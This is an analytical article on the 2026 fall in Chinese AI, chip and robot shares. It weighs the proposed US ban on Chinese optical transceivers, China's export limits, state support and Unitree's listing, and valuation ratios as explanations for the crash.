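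New listings also complicate these figures. CXMT's debut on 27 July added 3.28 trillion yuan to the market's value, which by coincidence is also about $480 billion. If Won's figure compares the value of the whole market before and after the two weeks, CXMT's arrival offset part of the loss, and shares that were already trading lost more than 13 trillion yuan. If the figure excludes new companies, existing shares lost 10 trillion. Bloomberg's total may understate how much investors lost on the shares they already held in May for the same reason.

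## Why did prices fall?

The events that traders and analysts have blamed for the crash all came after it had begun. The STAR 50 lost 10% on 1 and 2 July. News of a US plan to ban Chinese data-centre parts came out on 4 August, the US-China summit took place in late September, and China proposed its own limits on AI exports on 16 October. These events may explain why prices kept falling, or why some shares fell further than others, but they can't explain the first losses.

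Other possible causes can't be tied to a single date. Traders told Reuters that high share prices and tax bills had contributed, and other accounts mention foreign selling, rising bond yields, weak demand in China, and investors who had borrowed to buy shares. High prices left the shares vulnerable to bad news, and AI shares fell in other countries too. One way to assess the remaining explanations is to check whether the shares that each cause should have hurt most fell the most.

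### The proposed US ban on optical parts

Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink make optical transceivers, also called optical modules. A transceiver turns electrical signals from a server into light, which travels through a fibre-optic cable to another transceiver that turns it back into electrical signals. AI chips in a data centre have to exchange data constantly to work as one system, so some data centres need millions of these devices.

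Both companies depend on foreign customers. In 2025, Innolight earned 90.58% of its revenue outside mainland China and Eoptolink earned 96.16%, according to 郑 and 张's *“易中天”市值跌超1000亿元，美国禁令或扰乱光模块供应生态* (2026). The US alone provided 62% of Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China AI hardware stocks slump after news US plans to ban imports* (2026). Eoptolink's 96.16% is only an upper limit on its US share because it includes Europe and other regions.

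Chinese customers could not easily replace American ones. The research firm Counterpoint, which 郑 and 张 cite, says that limits on AI chips keep Chinese computing clusters small, so they still use transceivers that carry 100 or 400 gigabits of data per second. The more valuable transceivers, which carry 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits per second, go mainly to customers abroad, especially in the US.

The proposed ban comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, which also decides which electronic devices companies may sell in the country. On 22 July it voted to bar devices with key hardware from Chinese companies on its list of security risks, which includes Huawei and ZTE, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). Two weeks later, Reuters reported that the FCC was also drafting a ban on imports of new models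 of Chinese optical transceivers, in a story reprinted as Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). US officials feared that China could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. They hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year, but they could still change it or drop it.

According to a Chinese institute cited in *Small Agency, Big Reach* (Zhou, 2026), this task fell to the FCC rather than the much larger Commerce Department because the White House wants to restrict Chinese technology without provoking Beijing into ending trade talks, and FCC rules attract less attention. The FCC can also restrict a whole category of foreign products without naming China, then exempt the suppliers it trusts.

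After August, most of the news about the plan was less threatening. In September the FCC completed stricter equipment-approval rules, which leave out optical transceivers, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Four US senators then introduced a bill on 25 September that names Innolight and Eoptolink. But the bill covers only sensitive government systems and would give the government five years to comply, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026).

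In October Morgan Stanley told clients that the FCC might ban only transceivers that carry 3.2 terabits per second. The bank expects factories to increase production of these in 2028 and data centres to install them widely in 2029. By 11 November the FCC had not issued a ban, and Microsoft and other companies had urged the government to abandon it, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Microsoft has 35 data centres under construction in the US and plans another 134. An industry lobbyist warned that AI chips the companies had already bought could sit idle for lack of transceivers.

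Counterpoint estimates that the American makers Coherent and Lumentum would need more than one or two years to replace what Innolight and Eoptolink supply. Innolight has about 27% of the world market for data-centre transceivers by revenue, ahead of Coherent with 17%.

Both Chinese companies also have factories in Thailand. These could protect them if the US banned transceivers by country of manufacture. The Senate bill would ban them by maker, so moving production to Thailand would not avoid that ban.

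### How much of the fall can the ban explain?

The best evidence that the threat of a ban mattered is the fall in share prices on 5 August, the first trading day in China after the news. By midday, Innolight had fallen 7.64% and Eoptolink 5.71%. The two companies and TFC Optical, which makes transceiver components, lost a combined 128.9 billion yuan of market value that morning. Technology shares elsewhere in Asia were rising at the time, according to a headline beside the Reuters story, so a general loss of interest in technology doesn't explain the drop.

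But the fall that morning was small compared with the roughly 60% that both companies had lost by late October. Suppose that losing the entire US market would cut Innolight's value by 62%, the US share of its revenue. A 7.64% fall would then mean that investors thought such a loss was about 12 percentage points more likely than before. For the ban alone to explain a 60% fall, they would have had to go from expecting no ban to being almost certain that Innolight would lose every American customer. The FCC's plan covered only new models, and later reports suggested that it might be even narrower.

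The two shares had also been falling before the news, after reaching their highs in June and July. Reuters wrote on 5 August that Chinese AI hardware shares had already been through a "savage sell-off". On 30 July Innolight's new H-shares fell below their offer price on their first day of trading, according to a headline on the news site 第一财经.

Companies that sell few products in the US did almost as badly. MetaX and Moore Threads, whose investors were betting on Chinese demand for Chinese chips, had lost about half their value by late October. A ban on Chinese transceivers in American data centres would not take away these two companies' customers. It may partly explain why the optical companies lost more, at 60%. But exporters had also gained far more than other AI companies during the rally, so they may have fallen further partly because they had more gains to lose.

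The indexes don't clearly show that the ban caused the fall either. ChiNext, which includes both optical companies, had fallen 36% by mid-October, slightly less than the STAR 50, according to Free Press Journal. ChiNext fell faster only after that, losing about another 21% by 26 November while the STAR 50 lost about 12%. By then the reported US plan had become milder.

### China's own limits on AI exports

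The Reuters analysis begins by linking the crash to worries about AI demand and "curbs on Chinese exports". The rest of the article mentions only foreign bans on Chinese equipment, but on The Straits Times' website the quoted phrase links to a story about China's own plans to limit exports. Those limits would stop Chinese companies from sending certain technologies abroad, whereas a US ban would stop American companies from buying Chinese transceivers.

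On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies outright, including AI models trained on important Chinese data and AI tools that generate malicious code.

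It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an API, which lets their software send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts this kind of access.

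Developers could lose some foreign customers who want to run a large model on their own servers because of these limits. But Alibaba trades in Hong Kong and New York, and Moonshot was still private at the start of the year, so neither company's losses would show up in the STAR 50. The index contains many chip companies, and the draft covers design technology for some AI processors and memory chips. That could affect companies that want to license their designs abroad, but it matters much less to those that sell finished chips to Chinese customers.

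A bigger problem for this explanation is that the draft came too late to explain most of the crash. By 17 October, the day after the ministries published it, Free Press Journal was already reporting a fall of nearly 40% in the STAR 50. The draft may have contributed to the further losses in late October and November.

### The September summit and weak demand

Growth shares fell sharply on 28 September, when ChiNext lost 4.5%. China Economic Review attributes the fall partly to the summit, which had brought some relief on tariffs but no breakthrough in the wider disputes over trade and technology. It also cites Chinese industrial profits, whose growth slowed from 11.2% in July to 4.2% in August as weak demand and excess capacity kept companies from raising prices.

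Hopes for the summit had helped lift ChiNext from about 3,286 to 3,400 in the week to 21 September. The index closed at 3,140 on 28 September, more than erasing that gain. Either the summit left investors gloomier than they had been before the rise, or other news added to the losses.

The Senate bill against Innolight and Eoptolink may have been part of that news. The senators introduced it on Friday 25 September, and investors in Shanghai and Shenzhen could first react on Monday. Communications equipment was among the industries that fell most that day. China Economic Review doesn't mention the bill, but the bill fits the pattern of losses at least as well as the summit does. The Hang Seng index rose 0.5% on the same day, which suggests investors had not become more worried about Chinese companies in general.

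Weak demand in China fits the pattern of losses less well. It should do the most harm to companies that sell to Chinese households, yet some consumer shares held up better than chip and communications shares on 28 September. From their peaks to 26 November, the STAR 50 lost about twice as much in percentage terms as the CSI 300, which includes consumer brands. Chinese household spending was also low while the STAR 50 was rising sharply, so low spending alone doesn't explain why the index started falling in July.

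Weak household demand in China could still have mattered indirectly. Profits at technology manufacturers had held up better than those of other companies, but China Economic Review noted that earnings growth increasingly depended on these manufacturers and on customers overseas. News of a foreign ban would therefore be more worrying than if Chinese households were spending freely.

### Bond yields and oil prices

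China Economic Review also mentions rising bond yields around the world. Higher yields reduce share prices because investors compare the profits they expect from a company with the interest a safe bond pays. If they require a return of 8% a year, 100 yuan of profit in ten years is worth about 46 yuan today. If they require 9%, it is worth about 42 yuan, a drop of 9%. The same change lowers the value of 100 yuan due next year by only 1%. Rising yields therefore most reduce the share prices of companies whose largest profits are far in the future.

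A simple formula shows roughly how much this could have mattered. If a company's profits grow at a constant rate *g* forever and investors require a return of *r*, its share price should equal next year's profit per share divided by *r* − *g*. At its peak, the STAR 50 traded at just over 80 times forward earnings, according to Free Press Journal, which implies a gap between *r* and *g* of about 1.25 percentage points. The Nasdaq 100's ratio of about 21 implies a gap of about 4.8 points.

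If higher yields caused all of the Nasdaq's 6% fall in October, the formula implies that *r* rose by about 0.3 percentage points. The same rise would take about 20% off the STAR 50. The formula is crude, because no company grows at a constant rate for ever, but it shows how the same change in yields can lower share prices far more in Shanghai than in New York. Even under this generous assumption, higher yields would explain only half of the STAR 50's 40% fall.

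The dates weaken the case for blaming US bond yields. The Nasdaq was at a record high in early October, when ChiNext had already lost more than a quarter of its value. If yields had been the main problem over the summer, American technology shares should have fallen too. Chinese savers also face strict limits on moving money abroad, so US bonds are not a realistic alternative for most of them.

The price of oil is an even less convincing cause. Expensive oil can raise inflation, interest rates and the costs of factories and transport companies, but chip designers use very little of it. When the optical shares tumbled on 5 August, oil had just had a two-day slump, according to another headline beside the Reuters story. A rise in oil prices therefore can't have caused that morning's losses, though one day isn't enough to rule out oil as a cause of the wider fall.

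### Foreign selling

Foreign investors withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) from mainland shares through the Hong Kong trading link between July and September. According to Free Press Journal, this reversed more than half of the previous three months' inflow. Foreign money had contributed to the spring rally and was leaving as prices fell.

The sum was small for a market of this size. It was about 3% of the mainland shares that foreigners held through the link at the end of June. It averaged about 1.4 billion yuan a day over the quarter's roughly 65 trading days, while investors traded 3.66 trillion yuan of shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen on 1 July.

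This comparison may understate the effect of foreign selling. Much of a day's trading is by people who buy and sell the same shares within days, whereas foreigners as a group sold more than they bought for three months. Other investors had to buy those shares, perhaps only at lower prices. If foreigners sold mainly chip and optical shares, the pressure on those would have been greater than the total suggests. But the estimate covers all industries and a whole quarter, so it can't show which shares they sold, or whether they sold before prices fell or in response.

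Foreign funds had not pulled out of China by late October either. The Reuters analysis cites HSBC research which found that funds in Asia had been selling over the previous three months but were still "overweight", meaning that Chinese shares made up a larger part of their portfolios than of the indexes they measure their performance against.

### Loans and tax bills

Some investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have been forced to sell. Suppose an investor borrowed half the price of their shares, and the broker could sell the shares once they were worth less than 130% of the loan. A 35% fall would bring them to that point. After a 60% fall, like Innolight's, selling all the shares would not repay the loan. Each forced sale pushes the price down a little, which can bring other borrowers to the same point.

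Such sales probably happened, because many shares fell by more than 35% and regulators still allowed investors to borrow as much as they put up. A sharp drop in margin loans (loans taken out to buy shares) during the worst weeks, especially in late July, would support the idea that these sales drove the crash. The Reuters analysis gives no figures for margin loans, but it does mention a crackdown on borrowing, which should have left fewer investors exposed when prices fell.

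The speed of the fall is only weak evidence of its cause. The loss of about 10 trillion yuan in two weeks in July could be a sign of forced selling, because brokers who force a sale don't wait for a better price. The CSI 300's 12 weekly losses in a row, some of them small, look more like a gradual loss of confidence.

Investors might also have to sell shares to pay tax on their gains, but the Reuters analysis doesn't specify which tax the traders meant by "tax bills", who owed it or when it was due. A tax on companies would instead reduce their profits, and a tax on trading would make each sale more expensive.

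China has long exempted individuals from income tax on gains from trading listed mainland shares. Unless that changed, a tax on gains is more likely to have affected companies, or founders who had owned shares since before their companies listed, than the small investors who dominate the market. Without knowing which tax it was, nobody can check whether the shares it affected fell more than others.

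### Which causes fit the dates?

The strongest evidence is that the proposed US ban caused extra losses among exporters. The news had a clear date, and shares in the companies with the most to lose fell immediately, while technology shares elsewhere in Asia rose. The timing also suggests that the summit contributed to the losses in late September, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Senate bill. Foreign investors sold shares during the fall, but they may have been reacting to it. China's own export limits could have affected only the later stages of the fall.

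Forced selling is a plausible but unproven cause of the fall. The tax explanation is a guess because no one has identified the tax, and there is little reason to blame oil.

None of this explains why prices began to fall on 1 July. The STAR 50 had risen almost 9% in the last two trading days of June, so some investors may have sold to take their profits. After such a fast rise, prices can fall without any bad news, because people who bought shares only because they were going up have a reason to sell as soon as they stop rising.

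## Did Beijing's push for AI cause the boom and the bust?

Some accounts blame the Chinese government for both the rise and the fall. Schwartz writes in The Week of the country's "big bet" on AI. D'Silva argues in Finshots that government backing "acts like an official stamp of approval" for small investors.

Neither explainer sets the argument out in full, but it depends on four claims:

1. The state put large sums into AI, chip and robot companies.
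2. It made it easier for them to list on the stock market.
3. Small investors took this as a promise of support.
4. Their buying pushed prices above what earnings could justify.

Official documents can largely show what the state promised and which listing rules it changed, but it is much harder to find out what millions of small investors believed.

### State money for AI and chips

The main policy document is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), better known as the AI Plus plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 26 August. Its targets mostly concern the use of AI. The government wants six areas, including science, industry and public administration, to use it widely by 2027, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). The State Council also called for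 more financial support and a role for state capital, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* notes, but it didn't set an amount.

The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, from October 2025, endorsed the AI Plus campaign and promised "extraordinary measures" to develop chips, but didn't include a budget. For spending figures, one has to look at the state's investment funds and at local plans such as 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), from the government of Chongqing, a large city in south-west China.

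| Measure | Date | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third phase of the national chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Capital that its shareholders have promised |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | about 60 billion yuan | Promised capital, some of it from the chip fund |
| National venture guidance fund | March 2025 | nearly 1 trillion yuan | Public and private money that the government hopes to attract over 20 years |
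| Chongqing's AI plan | July 2026 | 250 billion yuan | Target for the size of the city's core AI industry in 2030 |
| Social security fund's purchase of Unitree shares | August 2026 | 141 million yuan | Money paid for shares |

The Unitree share purchase is the only one of these sums that a state investor is known to have paid for a stake in a particular company. The Chongqing figure isn't state spending. Adding up the rest would count some money twice, because the chip fund invests in the AI fund.

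The chip fund's shareholders, which include the finance ministry and large state banks, promised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024. That is slightly more than the two earlier phases combined, which had 139 billion yuan (2014) and 204 billion yuan (2019). But shareholders pay in their capital over several years, and the fund then needs time to invest it, so the 2024 total doesn't show how much had reached chip companies by the time the STAR 50 peaked.

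Even if the chip fund had already spent all of its 344 billion yuan (about $51 billion), that would be less than 2% of the $2.8 trillion that Goldman attributes to rising prices of Chinese AI shares. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a small amount of buying can add a lot to market value. But the chip fund mostly finances factories and companies directly rather than buying shares on the stock exchange, and the venture guidance fund is for young companies, most of which are years away from a listing.

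The state also supports AI companies as a customer. In late 2025 officials told data centres that receive state funding to use Chinese AI chips, which helped companies such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Demand for humanoid robots comes mostly from universities and government-backed projects, according to *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing*, a Reuters explainer in The Standard. This support raises a company's actual sales, so it may justify a higher share price. The danger for investors is that officials may stop buying before other customers appear.

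### Easier stock market listings

The second claim has better evidence. The STAR Market has accepted loss-making companies since it opened in 2019, if they meet other conditions, such as a minimum expected market value. In June 2025 the CSRC created a separate tier for unprofitable companies. It also opened the most lenient listing standard, which requires no revenue, to AI companies with an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan. Moore Threads and MetaX were losing money when they listed later that year.

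Unitree was profitable and didn't need an exemption, but it benefited from a trial of "pre-review", which was also part of the June 2025 changes. In a pre-review, the exchange examines a company's application before the company formally files it. Unitree was the second company to use it, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a Chinese state news service. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the Shanghai exchange accepted the application on 20 March 2026 and that its listing committee approved it on 1 June. An earlier China Daily article, *China's Unitree clears STAR market listing review in record 73 days* (2026), called this a record, but the count leaves out the time the exchange spent on the pre-review.

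Faster listings help explain why Chinese AI companies had such a large combined market value. Goldman estimates that new listings added about $2 trillion. Faster listings explain high share prices less well, because they give investors more AI shares to choose from, which should hold prices down.

A new listing can temporarily have the opposite effect, though, if few shares are for sale, as with CXMT. Unitree sold 40.4 million shares, a tenth of the company, and judging by trading figures for 26 October, only about 7% of its shares were available to trade.

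### Who owned Unitree?

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, makes humanoid robots and robot dogs. Its robots became famous in China by dancing at the Spring Festival Gala, a variety show on state television. D'Silva calls the company "backed by state funds", which is true but leaves out its larger private investors.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, controls the company, according to The Standard. The food-delivery company Meituan was the largest outside investor before the listing, with 9.65%, and the venture capital firms HSG and MPCi held 7.11% and 5.45%. State-backed investors held 6.6% in total, compared with 22.2% for Meituan and the two venture capital firms. A robotics fund in Beijing held 3.83%, the China Internet Investment Fund held 2.11%, and the prospectus lists another 0.67% as directly state-owned.

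More state investors joined when the company went public. About a fifth of the shares on offer went to "strategic investors", which receive a guaranteed allotment and agree not to sell for a fixed period. They included the investment arms of China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom, and the AI developer DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *Unitree IPO 5,526 times subscribed by retail investors* (2026). China Daily (2026) reports that the largest was the national social security fund, which paid 141 million yuan for 2.31% of the shares on offer, or only about 0.2% of the company.

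The size of the stakes may not have mattered much to small investors. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that the fund's purchase showed long-term institutional investors recognized the robot industry's prospects. A reader could easily take this as official approval. The article also quoted an investor, Yang Shuning of Wenzhi Capital, who warned that Unitree's value depended on future profits and would come under pressure if its growth weakened.

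### Why so many people applied for shares

Unitree said small investors had applied for more than 8,000 times the shares reserved for them, while the figure in an exchange filing cited by Bloomberg was 5,526 times. Both are probably right, because when demand is this high, exchange rules move some shares from funds to small investors, which lowers the multiple.

Either number makes the enthusiasm look greater than it was. Applicants pay only if they win the lottery, so they can apply for far more shares than they can afford. They also had good reason to expect a quick profit. Before Unitree listed, STAR Market shares had gained an average of 466.6% on their first day of trading in 2026, according to another report in The Standard. The same gain on a winning lot of 500 Unitree shares, which cost 75,400 yuan, would be about 351,800 yuan.

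The 9.8 million orders for Unitree shares are poor evidence that small investors trusted Beijing. Applying was free, and at odds of one in 5,526, each application for a lot was worth about 64 yuan on average, so even someone who thought robots were useless and had never heard of the state's stake had reason to apply. CXMT's listing a few weeks earlier had drawn almost as many applicants.

First-day trading is better evidence of what people were willing to pay. Unitree's shares closed their first day, 19 August, 460% above the offer price, slightly less than the average first-day gain on the STAR Market that year. *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元* (董 and 任, 2026) reports that, of 15 companies that listed in August, two much less famous ones, 超纯应材 and 频准激光, gained more than Unitree. The first-day figures show no sign that state backing gave Unitree's shares an extra push.

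Investors may have seen all STAR Market companies as having official support, in which case the comparison wouldn't reveal its effect. New shares on all mainland markets gained an average of 276%, well below the STAR Market's figure. But technology was popular with investors in many countries, so some of that gap would probably have existed without Beijing's help.

### When did Unitree's shares halve?

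The table shows Unitree's share price. Prices for 15 October, 10 November and 30 November were taken during trading, and the others are closing prices unless marked otherwise.

| Date in 2026 | Price in yuan | Multiple of offer price | Compared with first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 150.80 | 1.0 | −82% |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 7.3 | +30% |
| 19 August | 845 | 5.6 | – |
| 26 August | 591.53 | 3.9 | −30% |
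| 18 September | 514.98 | 3.4 | −39% |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 2.7 | −52% |
| 26 October | 672 | 4.5 | −20% |
| 10 November, high | 809 | 5.4 | −4% |
| 30 November | 818.25 | 5.4 | −3% |

Unitree's share price first fell to half of its opening level on 2 September, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). By mid-October it was also less than half of its first-day close. But it then rose 66% in seven trading days, according to 张's *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元，盘后紧急提示，人形机器人尚处商业化早期* (2026).

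The seventh of those days was 26 October, when Reuters published its analysis and reported that Unitree's shares had halved since they started trading. This was out of date. On The Straits Times' website, the statement links to a column from 6 October, *China’s robot boom hits an unexpected speed bump* (Tan, 2026). The shares had lost more than half their value from the peak at that time, but at the close on 26 October they were 20% below their first-day close and 39% below the opening price.

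Unitree's shares kept rising in November, while the STAR 50 fell to its lowest level since the peak. The shares reached twice their October low on 10 November (东方财富网, *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元*, 2026) and had almost returned to their first-day close by the end of the month (东方财富网, *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落*, 2026). Unitree, one of the best-known examples of the burst bubble, had recovered most of its losses within six weeks.

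The recovery doesn't prove that the price was reasonable. On 26 October Unitree warned investors that its shares traded at 465 times trailing earnings, against about 39 for its industry. It said that it knew of no undisclosed news and that its business hadn't changed much. The price rose by two-thirds in seven days without important company news, so it probably wasn't a careful estimate of future profits.

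### The fall in profit came later

D'Silva attributes the halving to Unitree's first earnings report after listing. The company published that report on 28 October, almost two months after its shares first halved. The price fell 4.3% the next morning, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026), and within two weeks it was well above its level before the report.

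Unitree's third-quarter report was also less gloomy than "profit down 17%" suggests. Revenue rose 70% to 665 million yuan, but net profit fell to 113 million yuan because costs rose faster. Spending on research and development grew to three and a half times its level a year before, mostly to pay for AI models that control robots, computing power and more engineers. The increase, about 91 million yuan, was almost four times the fall in profit.

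Unitree's net profit for the first nine months of 2026 rose 271%, mainly because it had recorded a large one-off cost for employee shares a year earlier (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*). Without one-off items, profit fell 19%. Net profit in the third quarter fell by about half from the second quarter.

People who bought in August could have seen this coming. Unitree's prospectus disclosed that profit without one-off items had fallen 53% in the first quarter, and warned that large-scale use of its robots remained uncertain. At the opening price of 1,100 yuan, the company was worth about 1,600 times its 2025 net profit, or about 750 times its profit without one-off items. At that share price, profit without one-off items would have to grow 25-fold to bring the ratio down to the Nasdaq 100's 30.

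Buyers at Unitree's opening price very plausibly paid more than earnings could justify. But the state-backed strategic investors had no part in setting that price, since they had bought at 150.80 yuan and could not yet sell. Even at the first-day closing price, the social security fund's stake was worth about 789 million yuan, or 3.4% of the 23 billion yuan of Unitree shares traded that day. At the low in October, the fund still had a paper gain of 168%. The investors who lost money had bought on the open market and either sold too soon or paid close to the opening price.

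### Chen Wensheng and the promise of support

The most direct evidence for the third claim comes from Chen Wensheng, the small-business owner from Hainan, who told Reuters about buying shares because of apparent official support. By October, Chen and friends had unrealized losses.

It is one person's recollection after losing money, when people may be more inclined to blame somebody else. Reuters doesn't say which shares Chen bought or when. The timing matters because Unitree began trading seven weeks after the STAR 50 peaked. Investors encouraged by the listing itself were too late to have caused the boom, although news of Unitree's fast approval came out during the steepest part of the rally.

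Still, Chen's reasoning was understandable. Officials had publicly set out to draw household savings into shares and wanted a steadily rising "slow bull" market. An investor could conclude that the government wouldn't let prices fall very far. If many people believed this, they would have taken more risk than usual, even without an official promise.

But a belief that Beijing would protect the whole stock market doesn't explain why people bought chip shares in particular. The median mainland share lost about 14% in the first half of 2026. The argument only works if investors expected special protection for technology companies, and Chen's account is the only direct evidence of this in the Reuters analysis. Better evidence would be a survey of investors, or a test of whether small investors paid more for shares in companies with state shareholders than in similar companies without them.

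### Official warnings

Some of the government's signals were negative. In November 2025 Li Chao, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of the risk of a bubble in humanoid robots, when the country already had more than 150 makers of them. Reuters mentions a crackdown on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, as well as the sales by state-backed investors. Share prices rose most steeply after Li's warning and the stricter borrowing rule of January 2026.

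Nine days after Unitree's debut, Li again told local governments and companies not to follow trends blindly (Cheng, *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market*, 2026). But investors could also find encouragement in the same press conference, where Li promised to help robot companies collect training data and to support developers of AI models for robots (Global Times, *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions*, 2026).

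In September regulators began to slow listings of other humanoid robot companies. They worried about high valuations and sales to state-backed projects that might not reflect real demand, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). The regulators used "window guidance", in which officials privately tell companies and banks what they expect without publishing a rule. Advance.hr's *Kina usporava planove proizvođača humanoida* (2026) cites one source who said new listings were frozen in practice and another who stressed that there was no formal ban.

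These steps came too late to have started the fall. Figures in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) show that Unitree's shares were already 46% below their opening price two days before Li spoke in August. They had lost more than half their value by the time the listings slowed. The STAR 50 had been falling since 1 July. The slower listings should also have helped Unitree's share price, because they left people who wanted to invest in humanoid robots with fewer alternatives.

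Beijing had not withdrawn its support for AI either. The AI Plus plan and the chip fund were still in place when prices collapsed, so the argument in Finshots and The Week does not by itself explain why investors changed their minds. Government support may have contributed to high prices, which can make a fall more likely. If so, Beijing would be partly responsible for how far the shares could fall, but not for when they fell.

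### How much of the blame does Beijing deserve?

Two comparisons give a rough idea of how much of the rise Beijing could have caused. Neither can produce an exact percentage.

The STAR 50 rose about 75% between April and June 2026, while South Korea's Kospi rose about 68%. If worldwide demand for chip shares alone would have raised the STAR 50 as much as the Kospi rose, Beijing's policies and all other local causes account for only about a tenth of the Chinese rise. That estimate is probably too low, because the Kospi contains companies such as SK Hynix that were already very profitable, and Chinese chip shares might have risen much less without state support. South Korea's government was also trying to raise share prices.

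The other comparison is between Chinese AI companies that sold mainly within China and those that exported. By Goldman's figures, the first group returned about 42% from the start of 2025 to June 2026, and the exporters returned 126%. Beijing's support should matter most to companies that depend on Chinese customers, yet they gained a third as much. Even if the whole 42% were due to Beijing, and exporters received the same benefit, two-thirds of the exporters' gain would need another explanation. Not all of the 42% was due to Beijing, because DeepSeek's success and a general rise in share prices also helped companies that sold within China.

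Beijing's share of the blame must also differ between companies. It is small for Innolight and Eoptolink, which earned over 90% of their revenue outside mainland China. It is larger for Moore Threads and MetaX, because the state helped create demand for their chips and let them list while they were losing money. Unitree is somewhere in between. Officials sped up its listing and state television made it famous, but more than 40% of its sales were abroad, and private investors bid its shares up to seven times the price the state funds had paid.

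Tencent and Alibaba are hard to fit into this argument. The AI Plus plan promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, which should benefit large developers and cloud companies, yet Tencent's and Alibaba's shares fell sharply in the first half of 2026. Both trade in Hong Kong, where foreign investors have more influence, so their fall doesn't rule out a "stamp of approval" effect on the mainland. But it shows that Beijing's support was not enough to make an AI company's shares rise.

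## Could the companies earn enough to justify their prices?

Reuters put the STAR 50's highest trailing price-earnings ratio at nearly 250. If share prices stayed the same, profits would have to grow 8.3-fold to bring the ratio down to 30, the same as the Nasdaq 100's. If profits grew 30% a year, that would take about eight years.

| Trailing ratio of the STAR 50 | Growth in profits needed to reach 30 | Years at 30% a year | Years at 100% a year |
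|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (the high) | 8.3-fold | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 (late October) | 3.3-fold | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 86 (12 November) | 2.9-fold | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The November ratio comes from 中财网's *科创50超跌筑底 AI芯片需求回暖带动估值修复* (2026). The table assumes that investors will accept a share price that doesn't move for years. If the price has to rise by 8% a year to make the shares worth holding, the eight years in the first row become more than eleven.

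A ratio of 30 is only a rough benchmark. A company still growing quickly at that point may justify a higher ratio, and a memory-chip maker at the top of its cycle may justify only a much lower one.

### Why do the published ratios differ?

Free Press Journal gives a much lower figure for the June peak, just over 80, because it compares prices with forecast profits instead of past ones. Both figures can be right if analysts expected profits to roughly triple. 中财网 gives a forecast of 192% growth for 2026, which would nearly triple 2025 profits.

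That forecast may be too optimistic. Profits at the index's members grew by 126% in the first nine months of 2026, so meeting the forecast would take an extraordinarily profitable fourth quarter, unless the companies earned very little in the last quarter of 2025. If profits grow by 126% over the whole year, shares priced at 80 times the year's forecast profit will have cost about 104 times the actual profit.

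Loss-making companies make the trailing ratio especially unstable. Suppose an index has two companies, each worth 100 billion yuan. One earns 4 billion yuan a year and the other loses 3 billion. Together they earn 1 billion, so the index trades at 200 times earnings. If the second company cuts its loss to 1 billion, the ratio drops to 67, although neither share price has moved. Excluding the loss-making company gives a ratio of 25 in both cases.

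The ratio also changes when companies publish results. At the end of June, the latest reports covered the first quarter, so trailing profits ran from April 2025 to March 2026. By mid-November, they ran to September 2026. 中财网's *半导体中国增速超131% 科创50估值达历史79%分位* (2026) put the STAR 50's ratio at 119.5 in early October, and the newer results help explain why it then fell to 86.

The same article gives ChiNext's ratio as only 34.8 in early October, and 证券时报's *科技股估值进入相对低位 机构看好二十七股上涨空间* (2026) reports that it was below 30 by the end of the month. ChiNext went on to lose half its value from the end of June, slightly more than the STAR 50, so extremely high ratios can't fully explain the crash.

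### Did profits grow as much as the ratios imply?

The STAR 50 fell 40% while its trailing price-to-earnings ratio dropped from 250 to 100, which implies that profits rose by about half. This estimate depends on which day's index level is used. On 29 October the index was briefly 45% below its high, according to 金融界's *科创50创去年9月以来新低，较年内高位回撤45%* (2026). With the same two ratios, a 45% fall would imply profit growth of only 38%.

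毛 (2026), in *科创板三季报含金量凸显！*, reports that the STAR 50's members made a combined profit of 46.9 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 133%. This excludes two chip manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, which had not yet published their results. Adding SMIC brings the total to about 54 billion yuan, roughly 30 billion more than in the same period of 2025, or about 10 billion more per quarter on average.

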